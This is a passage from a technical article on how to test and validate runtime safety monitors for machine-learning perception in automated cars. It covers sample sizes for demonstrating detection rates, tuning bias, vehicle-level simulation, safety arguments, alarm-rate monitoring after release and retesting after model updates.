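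This conclusion depends on the test images, though. With medium defocus blur, the image-property check stopped all 421 errors per 1,000 images by rejecting everything, while the feature check stopped 94. If half the test images were blurred and the rest unaltered, the image-property check would stop 231 errors per 1,000 images and the feature check 67. If only one image in a hundred were blurred, they would stop 45 and 41, and the image-property check would reject more than twice as many correct results as the feature check. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* also found that evaluation choices change how good a monitor appears, and argues for stating the safety assumptions explicitly. A carmaker should therefore report results separately for each condition and weight them by how often the condition occurs.

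Three other practices apply to cars. Developers can split data by location, use the same three measures for every monitor, and run the input checks before the network so that the feature check only has to evaluate the inputs that pass.

These figures do not apply to cars. Dario and colleagues used only synthetic images and left out the real footage in the dataset. Each image contained one runway, and any missed or false detection made the image count as wrong. A street image may contain ten road users. If a detector finds each with 95% probability, it finds all ten in only 60% of images. The other 40% would count as dangerous even if most of the missed road users were far from the car's path. Car developers therefore have to count errors per relevant object or per event. A car's operational design domain is also harder to check than a landing approach, which Dario and colleagues reduced to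 six numbers for position and attitude.

### How many tests are enough

If a check detects a share p of all abnormal inputs, the probability that it detects n independent ones in a row is pⁿ. For p = 99%, this probability falls just below 5% at n = 299. If a check detects 299 independent abnormal inputs without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99%. A test that allows misses needs more trials:

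| Detection rate to show | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose the number of permitted misses before the test. Otherwise it can repeat a failed test until the check passes, and a check that detects exactly 99% has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

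A check that detects more than 99% of abnormal inputs can still fail the 299-trial test. One that detects 99.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one that detects 99.9% passes 74% of the time. Developers who need to demonstrate 99% detection should aim well above it or plan for a larger test.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Thirty seconds in one fog bank at ten frames per second gives 300 images but little more than one independent trial. Trials from different days, roads and vehicles are better. Each condition also needs its own full set of trials. If a team divides 299 trials among snow, flooded roads, people lying down and animals, it has about 75 for each, enough to demonstrate a detection rate of only 96%. Showing 99% for all four takes 1,196 trials. Showing it for the 1,728 combinations of conditions in Hawkins's list would take more than 500,000, so a team has to group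 combinations and justify the grouping.

Some teams use an approximate formula instead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adds a margin to each measured error rate γ:

margin = z × √(γ × (1 − γ) / n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With errors in 2% of 400 cases, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the team would assume an error rate of 3.4%. But with no errors in 400 cases, γ and the margin are both zero, which would wrongly imply that the component never makes errors. For rare errors, the exact calculation behind the table is safer.

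A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about a monitor's true detection rate. Yang and Wang's monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, or 93.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Tests of rare errors also need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes needlessly less than once in 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of driving without such an event.

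### Tests that flatter the safeguard

Designers tend to test the faults they had in mind when they designed the check. Suppose a check detects every sudden jump in a signal but only 10% of slow drifts. A test with 95 jumps and five drifts gives a detection rate of 95.5%. If half the faults on the road are drifts, the detection rate on the road is 55%. The sample-size calculation cannot correct this, because it is valid only if the test faults are a random sample of real ones.

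People who did not design the check should therefore choose some of the faults. Hawkins has a separate group create the verification data for the stop-sign detector. In the SMIRK pedestrian system, the check rejected far more real pedestrians in a separate team's verification set than in the first test set. Recalls and customer complaints are another source of faults that no designer chose.

Yang and Wang look for weak rules before release by disturbing sensors and weather in simulation until a rule fails. They then adjust thresholds and time windows to reduce false alarms while preserving detection, and they credit this tuning for the absence of false alarms in their 100 ordinary scenarios. This is a sound way to design a monitor, but testing how well it works requires scenarios that were not used for tuning. They do not make clear whether the 100 scenarios were separate from the tuning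 set.

Choosing the best of many versions of a check inflates its measured detection rate more than adjusting a single threshold once. Suppose a team tests ten versions on the same 100 abnormal images, and each version truly detects 98% of abnormal inputs. Each has a 13% chance of a perfect result. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is perfect is 76%, and the team will probably select that one and report 100%. The image-property check for runways has eight limits, an upper and a lower one for each of four properties, so a team could try many versions.

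Developers can keep the final test independent by using three sets of data: one for building the check, one for choosing the thresholds and one for a single final test. If the check fails the final test and the developers change it in response, the test set has become tuning data and they need a new one.

### Testing the whole vehicle

A monitor's error rates do not measure how many collisions it prevents. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Researchers then count the critical failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

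The total number of collisions doesn't show how many the monitor caused. Suppose a car collides in 40 of 1,000 scenarios without the monitor and in 15 with it. If eight of the 15 happen only with the monitor, it prevented 33 collisions and caused eight. Those eight need their own analysis, since a needless stop may put different people at risk. The simulation also has to include traffic behind the car. The tests of Synergistic Simplex ran without other vehicles, so a needless stop could delay the car but could not cause a rear-end collision.

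A graded result gives more information than a count of collisions. The survey describes an evaluation of monitors for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. Each site has a safety score, so researchers can compare the drone's choices with and without a monitor. For cars, impact speed could serve the same purpose, because a monitor that reduces it from 50 to 20 km/h has helped even if the car still crashes.

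| Test | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare events, collisions, effects on other traffic | Simulated sensors and road users |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, lost messages, processor faults | The surroundings are still simulated |
| Test track | Real sensors, tyres and brakes | Few scenes, all staged |
| Public roads | False alarms, unexpected conditions | Genuine alarms are rare |

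Road driving alone cannot show a high detection rate. If a situation that should trigger the safeguard occurs once in 50 hours, encountering 299 of them takes about 15,000 hours. The same driving is valuable for measuring false alarms, because it includes the bridges, shadows and parked lorries that set off a check. Developers can collect this evidence before letting the check control anything, by recording when it would have intervened.

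The criterion for "safe" also has to match the test. Hawkins says verification should demonstrate that the network is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a competent human driver. The published haze test includes no human result for comparison, so the team would have to test drivers on the same scenes to support that claim. The use case ends with verification of the network, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 also requires confirmation that the AI system meets its safety requirements inside the surrounding vehicle system.

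### Putting the evidence into a safety argument

Test results become useful to a reviewer when an argument connects them to a claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to vehicles whose software is a single learned system. The study comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, which develops such software. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, the method uses side claims, which justify a step in the reasoning, and defeaters, which are explicit doubts. The developers must answer each doubt or accept it as a residual risk.

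For the haze check, an argument might contain the following, with invented results:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The check rejects at least 99% of images with haze above 0.5 |
| Evidence | It rejected all 299 foggy scenes in a test by a separate team |
| Argument | 299 independent trials without a miss support 99% with 95% confidence |
| Side claim | The scenes represent the fog in which the car will drive |
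| Doubt | Some of the fog was synthetic |
| Doubt | Low sun in fog may distort the haze estimate |
| Doubt | The car's camera will age |

The team could address the doubt about synthetic fog with a comparison on real recordings, and the doubt about low sun with additional scenes. It might accept the risk from the ageing camera until the first inspection if it can estimate how quickly images degrade and what the car would do, since without that estimate, marking the risk as accepted only shows that somebody noticed it.

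This claim is part of a larger one, that fog does not cause the car to drive past a stop sign. The larger claim has at least three parts: the check recognises the haze, the car reacts safely when the check rejects an input, and the network still finds signs in haze that the check accepts. The argument must also show that these parts cover every way fog can cause the failure. A reviewer might object that fog can also hide the road markings that the fallback needs.

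Chen and colleagues suggest looking for gaps under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the haze check, "people" would cover whoever labelled the fog levels, and "measurement" the instrument that measured visibility. They note that developers sometimes draw up the argument only to document decisions they have already made. Writing down the doubts before testing is more useful because developers can then use them to decide which tests to run.

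The method also shows where evidence is missing. Skoglund and colleagues' fault injection supports claims about how the battery-charge estimator reacts to corrupted inputs. But no test result would support the claim that their monitor prevents thermal runaway, because they left evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work.

### Alarm rates after release

A safety argument describes the conditions at the time of testing, and these change. Skoglund and colleagues call for in-service monitoring to verify that the assumptions behind the training data still hold. The simplest signal is the alarm rate of the input check, which a manufacturer can compare across places, weeks and software versions without labelling any images.

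If a check normally rejects inputs in two events per 100 km, and the cars in one city drive 5,000 km in a week, the manufacturer expects 100 events with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 140 is a strong sign that something has changed, such as the street lighting. A warning limit of 120 would be too low for a manufacturer that watches 200 cities, because chance alone would trigger about five warnings a week. Events that cluster, for instance during a storm, widen the normal range.

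A falling alarm rate also needs an explanation, because the roads may have become easier or the check may have stopped working. Skoglund and colleagues propose test patterns that compare an AI model's output with the expected behaviour. The check could be tested in a similar way. At every start, the software could feed it a stored image of dense fog and confirm that it rejects the image.

Alarm rates don't measure how many bad inputs the check accepts. To find these, people have to review a random sample of accepted images. If 299 independent images include no bad ones, the share of bad images among those accepted is probably below 1%. For each alarm, the car should record enough to explain it. Yang and Wang's monitor reports which rule the AI system broke, by how much, and the signals responsible over a period of time. A cluster of similar reports may reveal a weakness in the model or a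 rule that is too strict.

### Estimating performance per condition with CUBICS

An overall detection rate can stay constant while performance in fog collapses, because fog is rare. The separate estimates in CUBICS expose this, and Herd and colleagues update them with data from the road. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the car without influencing the driving. The estimate for each combination is:

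detection rate = (detected + 1) / (detected + missed + 2)

With no data, the formula gives 50%, and the result approaches the measured rate as data accumulate. Herd and colleagues applied it to an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. These are the results for people:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
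| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data or to restrict use in such conditions, but the evidence is strong enough that a team should restrict use first and then collect data. If the detector's true detection rate in fog were 65%, the chance of finding five or fewer of 22 people would be below one in 10,000, provided the people appear in different scenes.

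The same count works for an input check if "found" means a bad input was rejected and "missed" means one was accepted. On the road, it is hard to know which inputs were bad. Software can partly solve this by using later frames to label earlier ones. If the car clearly detects a stop sign at 20 m, the sign was also there at 80 m, so the earlier frames in which the detector missed it are examples of errors that the check should have stopped. This method leaves out signs that the car never detected, but a map could help identify those.

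CUBICS also accounts for uncertainty about the conditions. If the car's software assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a miss adds 0.8 to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear count. But wrong labels can greatly distort the estimate for a small group. If the software files 42 people from clear daytime images, 1% of that group, under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for fog rises from 25% to 50%. The method's formula then gives a lower uncertainty of 3%, so the wrong estimate also looks better supported. Herd and colleagues tested larger errors of this kind and found that the ranking of conditions by risk stayed the same, but a requirement set as an absolute figure depends on the estimates themselves.

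The counts also treat a missed person nearby the same as one far away, and they leave out conditions nobody listed. In the synthetic test, the method recovered the known failure rates of eight situations over 5,000 cycles, but the software always had correct information about which situation it was in.

### Retesting after an update

Old evidence can hide the effect of a model update, because CUBICS gives all observations the same weight regardless of age. Suppose a new model finds only 40% of people in clear daytime conditions. After 400 new observations, the combined estimate would fall only from 65% to 63%, because 4,242 old observations outweigh them. Herd and colleagues leave the discounting of old data to future work, so for now a team should start a new count with each model version and use the old count only for comparison.

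What a team has to repeat depends on what it changed:

| Change | What it can invalidate | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the input check | Missed detections, false alarms, availability | Both error rates on unused data, vehicle simulation |
| Retrained model | Limits on internal features, the kinds of errors that reach the bound | Refit the limits, then test the check and bound together |
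| New camera or processor | Brightness and haze limits, timing | Image tests, hardware-in-the-loop |
| Output bound | Stopping distances, priority of emergency braking | Boundary values, vehicle simulation, test track |

Retraining a model affects the check even if the check's code stays the same. The feature check for runways, for example, needs new limits because retraining changes the network's internal values. A check on image brightness keeps its false alarm rate, but the model may no longer make the errors that the check used to stop.

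*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* proposes a monitor that keeps learning from its existing state when a retrained model or new data arrives. It predicts the outcome for each new example before learning from it, and a running score tracks its accuracy. When the score is acceptable, a person reviews the monitor. The method saves data, but the running score combines results from many earlier states of the monitor, so it does not measure the accuracy of the version the car will receive. The method also lets developers train the monitor on validation and test data, which can then no longer serve as independent evidence. The final version therefore needs a test on data it has not seen.

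Testing frequent updates on fresh scenes is expensive. If a carmaker releases four versions a year and tests each on 299 fresh scenes for each of four conditions, it needs almost 4,800 new scenes a year. It can run old scenes automatically on every version to catch obvious deterioration, and save fresh scenes for versions that change a model, threshold or sensor. The old scenes become weaker evidence over time because developers keep fixing the problems found with them.
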